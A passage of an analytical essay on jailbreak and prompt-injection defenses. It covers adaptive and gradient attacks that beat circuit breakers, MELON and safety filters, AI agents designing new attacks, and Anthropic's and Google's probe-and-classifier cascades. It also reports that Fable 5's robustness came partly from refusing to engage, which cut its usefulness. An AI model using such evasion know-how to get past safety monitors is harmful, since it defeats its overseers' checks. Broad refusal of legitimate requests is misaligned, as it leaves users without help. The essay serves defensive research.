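The competition data are harder to interpret because participants differed in skill and effort from one challenge to the next, so the success rates reflect who took part as well as what the defense did. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, MELON reduced the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%, so people needed about 28 times as many submissions per success. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%).

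An attacker's cost also depends on whether a successful jailbreak can be reused. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each success works for n requests, the average cost per harmful answer is c/(pn). Suppose an attempt costs one cent and succeeds once in 500 tries. Each success then costs $5 on average, which might deter a casual user. If the same jailbreak works for 1,000 requests, the cost falls to half a cent per answer. A defense that forces attackers to start again for every request could therefore do more good than one that fails less often but lets attackers share the jailbreaks that work.

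Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a related distinction between average-case and worst-case progress. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case robustness has barely improved. Tests of recent closed models fit this pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises for harmful requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts, while attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded far more often. In the category that had worried the testers most, one model update cut the success rate of an adaptive search from 10.17% to 5.49%. These models come close to meeting the known-attack standard for fixed disguises, while adaptive attackers need more effort than before but still succeed.

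The same study found that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to adaptive search came from refusing to engage at all. Broad refusal can thus lower attack success, as it did for R2D2, but it also makes a model less useful to ordinary users.

### Whether testers and attackers need gradients

Nasr and colleagues recommend attacks that work on text because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and Rando and colleagues had already reached a similar view. In image research, white-box optimization found the strongest attacks, but the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. However, Nasr and colleagues tried a gradient attack on only one defense, RPO, so their direct comparison is limited. That attack succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning.

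If text attacks work as well as attacks that use the weights, testers have less need for the weights. But the attack that broke circuit breakers needed more than ordinary chat access. The attacker's score included the probability the defended model assigned to a target harmful answer, which a service that returns only text doesn't reveal. The attack also allowed five tries in each of 32 sessions per request, and a company could have blocked an account that behaved this way. Zou and colleagues had released their defended models, so testers could read the output probabilities and keep trying without being blocked. A company could allow the same through the kind of research interface that Schwinn and colleagues propose, with model versions that stay fixed for a guaranteed period.

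The same finding also weakens the claim that gradients help attackers, since text attacks work on models whose weights are private. But most of the concern about attackers remains, because an attacker who holds the weights can still retrain the model or remove its refusal direction. The finding therefore weakens that concern less than it weakens the case for openness in testing. Text attacks may also create a new use for open models. Nasr and colleagues used an attacking model with no safety training, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) used a version of GPT-5 retrained to drop its safeguards. People outside the large companies can get something similar only by starting from open weights.

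The search succeeded against MELON 95% of the time with full knowledge of how the defense worked and 76% of the time with no information about it, so keeping the design secret would have prevented some attacks but not most of them.

*Claudini* (2026) makes the judgment about gradients look less settled. It used AI agents to design new gradient attacks, starting from more than 30 published ones. The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best new attack made it pass 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier attack. Against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, another new attack succeeded every time, while the best earlier attack, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

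Gradient attacks were therefore weak partly because they were poorly tuned. Testers who relied on the older versions would have overestimated both defenses. *Claudini* did not compare gradient attacks with text attacks on the same task at the same budget, so it doesn't show that gradients are better. It does support the traditional case for white-box access, which is that it gives testers a useful additional check. Schwinn and Geisler's white-box attack on circuit breakers had also given a warning 15 months before the text attack succeeded, although it broke undefended models just as easily.

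Attackers also gain from this work. The agents developed the attack on MetaSecAlign using three smaller open models, and the best agent made much less progress without the library of published attacks. The researchers see limited potential for serious misuse because each attack needs gradients from its target. That requirement offers less protection when a company places an open safety filter, such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard, in front of a closed model. Anyone can download the filter and look for inputs it misses, though they would still have to get past the closed model.

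### Whether a broken defense is still a gain

A defender of open research can count all these breaks as benefits, because researchers had published their models and code, which let others find the flaws before anyone relied on the defenses. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their attacks would have been more dangerous than publishing them, since developers might deploy defenses that only appear robust. *Claudini* adds that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone publishes them.

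Some of the defenses were available to the public before their flaws came to light, so the claim that the flaws were found before anyone relied on them is only partly true. Gray Swan opened Cygnet, a model that included circuit breakers, to the public in July 2024, more than a year before Nasr and colleagues published their result. Google already offered Model Armor to cloud customers, and Protect AI and Meta had released their filters for general use. Nasr and colleagues don't report how many people depended on these products. The claim is stronger for defenses that remained research projects, such as Data Sentinel, which Nasr and colleagues broke about five months after its publication.

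Researchers ran an adaptive attack on Model Armor even though it is proprietary, so testing a defense requires suitable access but not necessarily public weights. The attack used Model Armor's confidence scores, and the team included Google DeepMind staff, so independent outsiders might not have been able to run the same test.

Counting each exposed flaw as a benefit can also overstate the value of open research. If open research produces a weak defense and then discovers the weakness, the discovery mostly cancels the false confidence that the defense created. Defenders end up about where they started, apart from the time they spent and whatever they learned. The gain is larger if closed companies would have invented the same weak defense and trusted it, or if the failure leads to a better design. Schwinn and colleagues note that the open release of defenses and models made white-box testing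 standard in image research. Yet after a decade of such testing, Rando and colleagues still consider robustness to small image changes largely unsolved. Nasr and colleagues also found language model researchers repeating evaluation mistakes that the image field had already identified.

For jailbreaks there are some signs of learning. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested their defense with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, citing Nasr and colleagues for the need to do so. They trained a model to process a disguised harmful request as if it were the plain version. For a plain request p and a disguised version q, the training loss is

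L = E_(p,q) [ Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_θ(q)[ℓ, t] − h₀(p)[ℓ, t]‖² ]

where h_θ(q)[ℓ, t] is the activation of the trained model at layer ℓ and token t, and h₀ gives the activations of the original, frozen model. The sum covers every layer but only about six tokens, the formatting that follows the request and opens the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues had found that activations at the end of this formatting mostly reflect the decision to refuse. Because the loss applies before the model starts to reason, the length of its reasoning doesn't matter, which avoids a difficulty with applying earlier adversarial training to reasoning models.

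Shah and colleagues trained five open reasoning models, each on about 100 pairs of requests plus 100 harmless ones. The adaptive attacker succeeded nearly every time against the original models but almost never against three of the five trained ones. Scores on MMLU dropped by a few points. The method did less well against prompt injection. The adaptive attacker still succeeded 37% of the time on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and the defense failed on Google's Gemma 4. The jailbreak result is the most encouraging of the adaptive tests, but Shah and colleagues trained both the defense and the attacker, as Derya and Sunar did for their replacement for JBShield. Independent attacks could give a worse result, as they did for circuit breakers.

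Other recent methods train an attacker and a defender together, so the attacks change as the defender improves. This is closer to the training that Nasr and colleagues credit with meaningful robustness in image research. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the trained attacker broke the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B on almost 56% of requests, given ten attempts at each, while the trained defender was relatively robust to it. This is expected because the defender had trained against that attacker, so the result gives little information about how it would handle a new one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) extends the approach to attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation.

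*IH-Challenge* tested whether a hardened version of GPT-5 Mini, a closed model, would keep following higher-priority instructions when a user tried to override them. The trained attacker rarely succeeded at first but improved steadily as training continued. Adding a monitor that checked the model's output lowered the attacker's success rate on all three sets of tests. The monitor therefore helped by making attacks harder, but it did not make the system robust to attackers who adapt. This is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' earlier finding that combining filters did not solve the underlying problem.

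## Whether the defenses reach deployed closed systems

A defense prevents misuse only on the systems that run it, and most of the methods described so far have no documented use in a closed commercial model. Activation probes are the exception. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google both published papers on probes that screen traffic to Claude and Gemini, respectively.

A closed developer has white-box access to its own model, so it could keep the weights private and still apply any method that researchers developed on open models. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes to know whether it does so and whether it got the method from open research.

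### Degrees of influence

A company adopts a method when it uses the published version, with the same training objective or detector design. It adapts an idea when it builds its own version from a published principle. It develops a defense independently when it reaches the same result through its own research.

Good evidence of adoption would be a technical report in which the company names the method and describes a matching procedure, or a product that contains the published code. Good evidence of adaptation would be a passage in which the company credits earlier work for a particular component and explains what it changed. Independent development is the hardest to show, because the best evidence would be internal records dated before the open work appeared, and companies rarely publish those.

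A citation alone is weak evidence that the cited work was used, because researchers also cite related work that they found after finishing their own. Credit for a specific formula or component is stronger evidence than a mention in a list of related work. The lack of a citation doesn't show that an idea went unused, since engineers can use a published idea without writing a paper.

### How Anthropic screens Claude's traffic

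Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. These are language models, separate from the Claude model they protect, that detect harmful requests and answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that other Claude models generate from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more compute and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

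The first version checked requests and answers separately, and attackers got past it by disguising them so that each looked harmless by itself. The disguises also made Claude less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. This difference worried the team because another attack might reduce Claude's abilities even less.

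Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while Claude is still writing. This cost 50% more than the first version, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system the cheap check is a linear probe on Claude's activations. At each token t it computes

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the activations from all layers at that token, joined into one long vector, and w and b are learned. The score z_t is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so 0 means even odds. The system smooths the scores over neighboring tokens to stop a single odd token from raising an alarm.

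Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. An ordinary loss would penalize the probe for giving the opening a low score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead minimize

L = Σ_t u_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), with u_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

where y is the label, z̄_t the smoothed score, ℓ the usual classification loss and τ a constant, set to 1. A token with a smoothed score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The harmless opening therefore hardly affects the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange affects it a great deal.

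The probe adds little computation because it uses activations that Claude already computes. Claude's architecture is confidential, so the paper illustrates the saving with Google's open-weight Gemma 3. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

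When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic. The final score combines both:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For illustration, suppose the probe gives 2, the classifier gives −3, and the system blocks anything above 0. The final score is −0.25, so the answer goes through. If the classifier had given −1, the final score would be 0.65 and the system would block the answer. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

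### What the published figures compare

The preprint and proceedings versions of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describe a system that uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. The conference listing describes a different system, which uses 5.4 times less compute than the same baseline and refuses 0.036%.

| System | Compute (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
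|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage cascade with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

150 divided by 27.8 is 5.4, and 150 divided by 3.5 is about 43. The listing therefore describes the cascade without the probe, in which a small language model does the first check. It mentions probes only as something the team explored, and it probably contains an earlier version of the abstract.

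Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the figure published for the original system in 2025. The version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Anthropic's estimate that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation fits the table better, since 3.5% of the original system's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

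The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Shadow deployments normally score real traffic without blocking it. But according to the paper, the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic refers to a deployment in the same month. The system is therefore probably in live use, though the 0.05% may not reflect refusals that users saw.

For the red-teaming, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could query the defended model but did not have its weights. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Participants worked for roughly 1,736 hours in total and found one such vulnerability, after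 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as an attack that gets answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

This is better evidence than most inventors offer for their defenses, because people with a financial motive attacked the finished system. Still, the counts are too small to rank the four systems with confidence. If the first and final versions were equally vulnerable, and their 14 vulnerabilities were spread randomly across all the queries, the final version would have had at most one about 15% of the time. Experts outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. The classifiers in these tests cover only those four kinds of weapons, so preventing other misuse of Claude depends on other safeguards.

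The probe clearly cut the cost of checking traffic, by a factor of eight, but there is little sign that it stopped more jailbreaks. The cascade without it had already reached a similar rate of vulnerabilities with slightly fewer refusals. The saving still matters because a company is more likely to check all its traffic if checking is cheap.

### Which open-model work Anthropic credits

The 2026 reference list includes Zou and colleagues' paper on circuit breakers and an early paper on latent adversarial training. Both appear as examples of fine-tuning a model with losses based on its internals, which isn't how Anthropic's classifiers work. The list doesn't include the paper reporting the discovery of the refusal direction or the ReFAT paper.

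Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite a line of work on probes that begins with Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016 and includes *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by several of the people who later developed circuit breakers. They give the most specific credit to a 2025 paper on activation probes by Alex McKenzie and colleagues, calling their own loss "closely related" to one in that paper. They say theirs differs by weighting the loss at each token instead of merging the tokens' scores into one prediction, and by smoothing the scores.

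This looks like adaptation, but it could also be a comparison added afterwards. Anthropic wrote in its public summary that the probes build on its own interpretability research. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The best probes detected requests about biological weapons roughly as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Retraining only the model's last layer worked as well as a classifier a quarter of the model's size. The researchers had not tried attacks aimed at these detectors and wrote that such testing should come before any real deployment.

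Their study also explains why Anthropic preferred monitors to circuit breakers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues name circuit breaking, which they call short-circuiting, as a way to build robustness into the model itself. They object that this risks side effects on the model's performance, makes the defense harder to patch, and complicates training that is already complex. The first worry is reasonable, since researchers measured losses of ability in open models after adversarial training. Anthropic can retrain or replace a monitor without changing Claude.

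So Anthropic's researchers knew the open-model work and passed over at least one of its main products. One of them, Ethan Perez, co-wrote both the 2026 paper and Sheshadri and colleagues' earlier paper on latent adversarial training. I think the probe falls somewhere between an adaptation of the open-model work and an independent development. The circuit-breaker paper had already tried probes that stop a harmful answer midway, but Anthropic doesn't credit it for that.

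### Google's probes for Gemini

The origin of the deployed defenses is easier to trace at Google. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they don't say that the deployed probes exactly match the published design.

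Their main difficulty was long inputs. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens. If ten harmful tokens score 8 and ten harmless ones score −1, the average is 3.5, and the probe raises an alarm. If the same ten harmful tokens sit among 100,000, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses them. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected looks at ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

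score = max_t [ Σ_j α_j v_j / Σ_j α_j ], with j running from t − 9 to t

Here v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is a learned weight for how much that token matters. In the example, the window covering the ten harmful tokens would score 8 regardless of the input's length.

Kramár and colleagues credit the learned weights, the idea behind attention probes, to a 2025 paper by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, who worked on the open-weight Gemma 2 9B. They credit the sliding window to McKenzie and colleagues. The Google researchers combined the two and put a small neural network in front. This is the clearest documented case of adaptation, since they name the components, credit their sources and describe the changes. They also cite the circuit-breaker paper as an example of the earlier probe designs that served as baselines.

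Even here, open weights only partly explain how the idea got from the Gemma paper to the Gemini one. Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda wrote both papers, so they may have brought the idea with them, and Gemma is Google's own model. Another of the baselines, a probe with a moving average, came from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude, which shows that one closed developer can adopt another's method from a paper, without any weights being released.

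The table gives the share of harmful requests that four of the detectors missed. Google made the rewritten requests by having Gemini 2.5 Pro work each attack into a story.

| Detector | Attacks in long inputs | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
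| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The new design solved the problem of long inputs but did almost nothing for rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite Nasr and colleagues on how hard that is. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The Gemini results and the attack on JBShield are both evidence against that as a general rule. Anthropic's probe has some advantages, though. It reads the answer as well as the request, and its attackers can't see the activations, whereas Derya and Sunar could. Requests about cyberattacks are also unusually hard to classify, because they resemble ordinary security work.

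Like Anthropic, Google reduces the problem by sending uncertain cases to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the two stages together cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, although the error bars overlap.

Kramár and colleagues also tested their probe designs on Gemma 2 9B with 12 public datasets, and they hope others will build on this part of the work. In these tests, the ordinary attention probe did as well as the new designs. The public datasets didn't reproduce the shift from short to very long inputs, so Google couldn't have used them to find out which probe it needed. Google learned that from inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which it built partly from its own users' coding requests.

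### OpenAI's published work

OpenAI has published research on probes but, unlike Google, has not linked it to a product. In April 2025, Tillman and Mossing studied an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labeled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, along with tests of factual errors and sentiment.

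Tillman and Mossing prefer to ask the model whether a passage contains, say, violence, and train a probe on the activations that follow the question. They describe this as a simplified variant of a method from *Representation Engineering*, though they train on labeled examples, whereas the original method finds a direction without labels. They found that their method needed less training data than an ordinary probe and worked better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it requires running the model again on the question. When that takes too much compute, they recommend probes that use the features of a sparse autoencoder.

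This is a clear adaptation, but of a research method. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a different kind of safeguard at OpenAI, based on the documentation for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, and nothing in their description involves activations. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and a more computationally intensive one examines those that do.

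### The claim of frequent adoption

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes methods and safeguards first developed on open models as "frequently adopted" by the developers of closed ones. If so, open research has affected closed products far more than the three companies' papers suggest.

The sentence has no citation, and neither does the one before it, which is only about the open and closed ecosystems influencing each other. The nearest citations are in an earlier sentence on the benefits of open models for research, access and transparency. The seven works cited there include Kapoor and colleagues' paper on the societal impact of open models, a US government report on open weights, the first *International AI Safety Report* and *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Judging by their titles, all seven are general works on open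 models or AI risk, and none surveys the safeguards that companies deploy. Bengio and colleagues also don't name a technique, a company or a number that would give "frequently" a definite meaning.

The claim of frequent adoption may be true of practices in general, which could include test sets, evaluation methods and training tools. The public evidence is much weaker for these jailbreak defenses. No document from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI discussed here reports using R2D2, continuous or latent adversarial training, ReFAT or circuit breakers in a closed product. Many developers use some kind of adversarial training, but that alone doesn't show that they took it from the papers on these defenses. Google's probes are a documented adaptation and Anthropic's may be one, so "sometimes adapted" would be easier to defend than "frequently adopted".

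The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months later, says that major developers now use techniques such as resistance to harmful retraining, filtering of training data and jailbreak defenses in their releases. Its example is OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI reported that even versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. The example shows that a company that mostly sells closed models uses these techniques when it releases weights, but it does not show whether the same techniques protect its closed models.

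## Whether the research needed open release

Anthropic and Google could study activations in Claude and Gemini without releasing the weights. Outside researchers had fewer options, so the case for crediting open release depends mainly on their work. For any set of weights, the counterfactual is the defensive research people would have done if the developer had kept those weights private and everything else had stayed the same, including the other models anyone could already download.

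One way to express what the release contributed is the delay it avoided:

D = min_i (a_i + s_i) − s₀

Here s₀ is the time the research takes with the new weights. For each alternative route i, a_i is the wait for access and s_i is the time the research then takes. A route that can't support the research counts as infinitely long. As an invented example, suppose a project takes six months with the new weights. If it would take seven months with an older open model that is available at once, the release saved one month. If no older open model exists, and the best alternative is a five-month wait for access to a company's servers followed by eight months of work, the release saved seven months.

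The formula treats every route as leading to an equally good defense, which may overstate the value of the alternatives. It should include only routes that researchers would have had. For example, it should exclude a research service that companies could have built but didn't, because that service would not have sped up anyone's work.

### Six routes to the same research

| Route | What it allows | Who is shut out |
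|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | Testing attacks, and filtering requests and answers | Anyone who needs to look inside the model or change it |
| Fine-tuning service | Training the model toward supplied answers, such as refusals | Anyone who needs activations or a new training objective |
| Supervised access to internals | In principle every method, with the weights on the developer's servers | Anyone the developer doesn't approve |
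| Research inside the developer | Every method, plus training data and real user traffic | Everyone who doesn't work there |
| Older or smaller open models | Every method, on a less capable model | People without suitable hardware |
| New open weights | Every method, on the newest open model | People who can't afford to run or retrain it |

The first two routes give too little access for most of the defenses that came from open models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access and fine-tuning with one's own loss function as white-box access. Rerouting and adversarial training with an away loss both need white-box access.

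Supervised access, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, could support both. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) adds that researchers can do some work on a model's internals without seeing them. They can train a probe without viewing the exact activations, or switch off part of a model without knowing its original values. A service could therefore let researchers compute a refusal direction and remove it without seeing the underlying numbers.

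Casper and colleagues describe two ways to provide such access. In the first, a researcher develops an experiment on a mock version of the model, then submits the experiment to run on the real one. In the second, the researcher works in a secure room at the company. They compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

Neither is easy to secure. Casper and colleagues warn that someone could reconstruct a model's parameters from the products of its weights and activations. Charnock and colleagues add that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. In 2024, Casper and colleagues still considered designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface an open research problem.

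A developer can also let approved researchers download the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) suggest this for models that are too risky for general release but valuable to science, and compare it to the controls on biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank. Meta gave researchers in universities, government and civil society similar access to OPT-175B, its 2022 language model, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). With the weights, approved researchers can use any method and repeat each other's experiments, but a single leak would turn the arrangement into an open release.

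### How much supervised access outsiders have had

In October 2023, Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" to give outside researchers output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, and versions that stay available after newer ones appear. More than two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators were often still limited to black-box access, typically for days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

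Even 20 days is short for inventing a defense. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods. Rerouting took only 20 minutes on one chip, so computing time isn't the main obstacle, but a team inventing such a method also needs time to try versions that fail.

Some outside researchers have had more than ordinary access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the o3 model's written reasoning to see how its behavior changed. UK AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks four developers for more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had. Extra tools and information help testers, but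 developing circuit breakers also required access to activations and the ability to train with a custom loss function.

Apollo Research says it has worked with all the leading developers on pre-release evaluations. In May 2026 it was still asking for access to activations and fine-tuning, and for the same access as the companies' own evaluators. Apollo has an interest in wider access, but its request suggests that outsiders did not routinely have this access.

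Regulation may change this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers who sign the EU code will give outside evaluators adequate access, such as access to activations and gradients. Apollo Research says those examples come from the provisions on in-house evaluators, so the code may promise outsiders less. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by the organization AVERI that demonstrates one way to give auditors secure access to non-public information. It also reports that an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028.

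A right to audit a model does not include a right to experiment on it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, which avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Black-box access may be enough for an auditor who wants to find out whether a system fails, but a researcher developing a defense has to change the system and see whether it then fails less often.

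Supervised access was therefore a weak substitute for open weights in 2024, when researchers developed most of these defenses. Companies may have had little reason to build research services while open models met the demand. But Casper and colleagues point out that, without legal requirements, developers also have strong incentives to limit what outsiders can see.

### Who relied on open models

Bucknall and Trager measured how much safety research relied on each kind of model access. They collected 66 AI safety papers published from 2020 to April 2023 and recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

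| Researchers | Own organization's model | Service | Open model | Several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms (37 papers) | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities (18) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Firms and universities together (10) | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seventy percent of the papers from firms used only the firm's own models, while 56% of the papers from universities used only open ones. Without open models, the firms would have lost little of this research, but the universities would have lost most of theirs unless their researchers had found another way to do it.

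The sample probably understates the role of open models. Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organizations and added papers that cited them, which favors research by firms. Only seven papers in the sample concerned robustness, and three of those used open models. The sample also predates the suffix attack of July 2023 and the defenses that followed it.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based at universities, said that access to models largely determined which projects they pursued. One recalled "entire projects" that the lab had passed over for this reason. Another needed to fine-tune a capable model but found the largest open ones too expensive and complicated to work with, so open release did not help.

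### What each defense required

All the training methods need gradients with respect to the weights. The table shows what else each defense needed and the closest substitute researchers could have used if no open model had existed.

| Defense | Models used | Other gradients | Activations | Weights changed | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Mistral 7B | Input tokens | Not needed | Yes | Supervised access with a custom loss |
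| Continuous adversarial training | Five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters | Embeddings | Not needed | Yes | Supervised access that accepts altered embeddings |
| Latent adversarial training | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Activations | Changed | Yes | Supervised access that accepts altered activations |
| Refusal direction | 13 models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | None | Read and changed | Not needed | Supervised access to activations |
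| ReFAT | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | None | Read and changed | Yes | Research by Meta's staff on unreleased models |
| Circuit breakers | Mainly Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | None | Read | Yes | Supervised access with a custom loss |
| MixAT | Several models, up to Qwen2.5 32B | Embeddings | Not needed | Yes | Supervised access that accepts altered embeddings |
| Activation consistency training | Five open reasoning models | None | Read | Yes | Supervised access with a custom loss |
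| Anthropic's probe | Claude | None | Read | No | Not needed, because staff did the research |
| Google's probes | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2 9B | None | Read | No | Not needed, because staff did the research |

An ordinary service or a standard fine-tuning service would not have been enough for any of the first eight defenses. For most of them, the nearest substitute was supervised access, which outsiders rarely had. ReFAT is the exception because its developers worked at Meta and could have used unreleased Llama models.

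If every developer had kept its chat models private, outside researchers would probably have produced these defenses much later or not at all. Company staff might have discovered some of them, but they would have had to choose to work on them and publish the results. This research therefore seems to have needed some open models.

### The argument from small models

The research did not necessarily need any particular release, or one close to the frontier. Most of the training methods were developed on models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest models in the table, at 70 and 72 billion, were used only in work on the refusal direction, which doesn't require retraining. None of these defenses came from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in July 2024.

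Llama 3 8B is a useful test case because three of the defenses used it within five months of its release in April 2024. Each team also used an older model. Circuit breakers worked on Mistral 7B, so they would have looked promising without Llama 3. Yu and colleagues used Mistral and Gemma for ReFAT, and Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 2 for latent adversarial training. If Meta had withheld Llama 3, the delay to these three methods would probably have been short.

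Zou and colleagues did learn from Llama 3 that they needed to train on harmful answers without the requests, because the model already refused most harmful requests. They might not have seen this need with Mistral, which refused far less often. The lesson came from Llama 3's better refusal training, not from a size or general ability close to the frontier.

A new release can also matter when it is the first of its kind. Shah and colleagues needed models trained to reason before they answer, and older open models, such as a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, lacked that training. The models they used included GPT-OSS-20B, so even this research didn't depend entirely on the largest systems.

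### Whether the defenses behave differently at scale

The argument from small models is weaker if results on them don't carry over to the large reasoning models and agents that most need protection. The evidence on whether they carry over is mixed.

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in every chat model they tested, including the largest. Some defense failures also occur in both small and large models. The AI-designed gradient attack in *Claudini* succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, just as Nasr and colleagues' attack did against circuit breakers on smaller models.

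There is much less evidence about whether successful defenses carry over to other models. HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within a model family, but that result came mostly from models without special defenses. The largest model that the developers of these methods trained adversarially was Qwen2.5 32B. Activation consistency training nearly eliminated successful adaptive jailbreaks on three reasoning models but not on the other two, so a defense's success can vary even among open reasoning models.

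Google's work on probes is the best-documented case in which open research would have missed a problem, because the new designs' advantage on Gemini didn't appear in tests on Gemma 2 9B. But that advantage came from very long inputs, and it isn't clear that model size contributed, so an outside team with a small model and suitable long documents might have found it.

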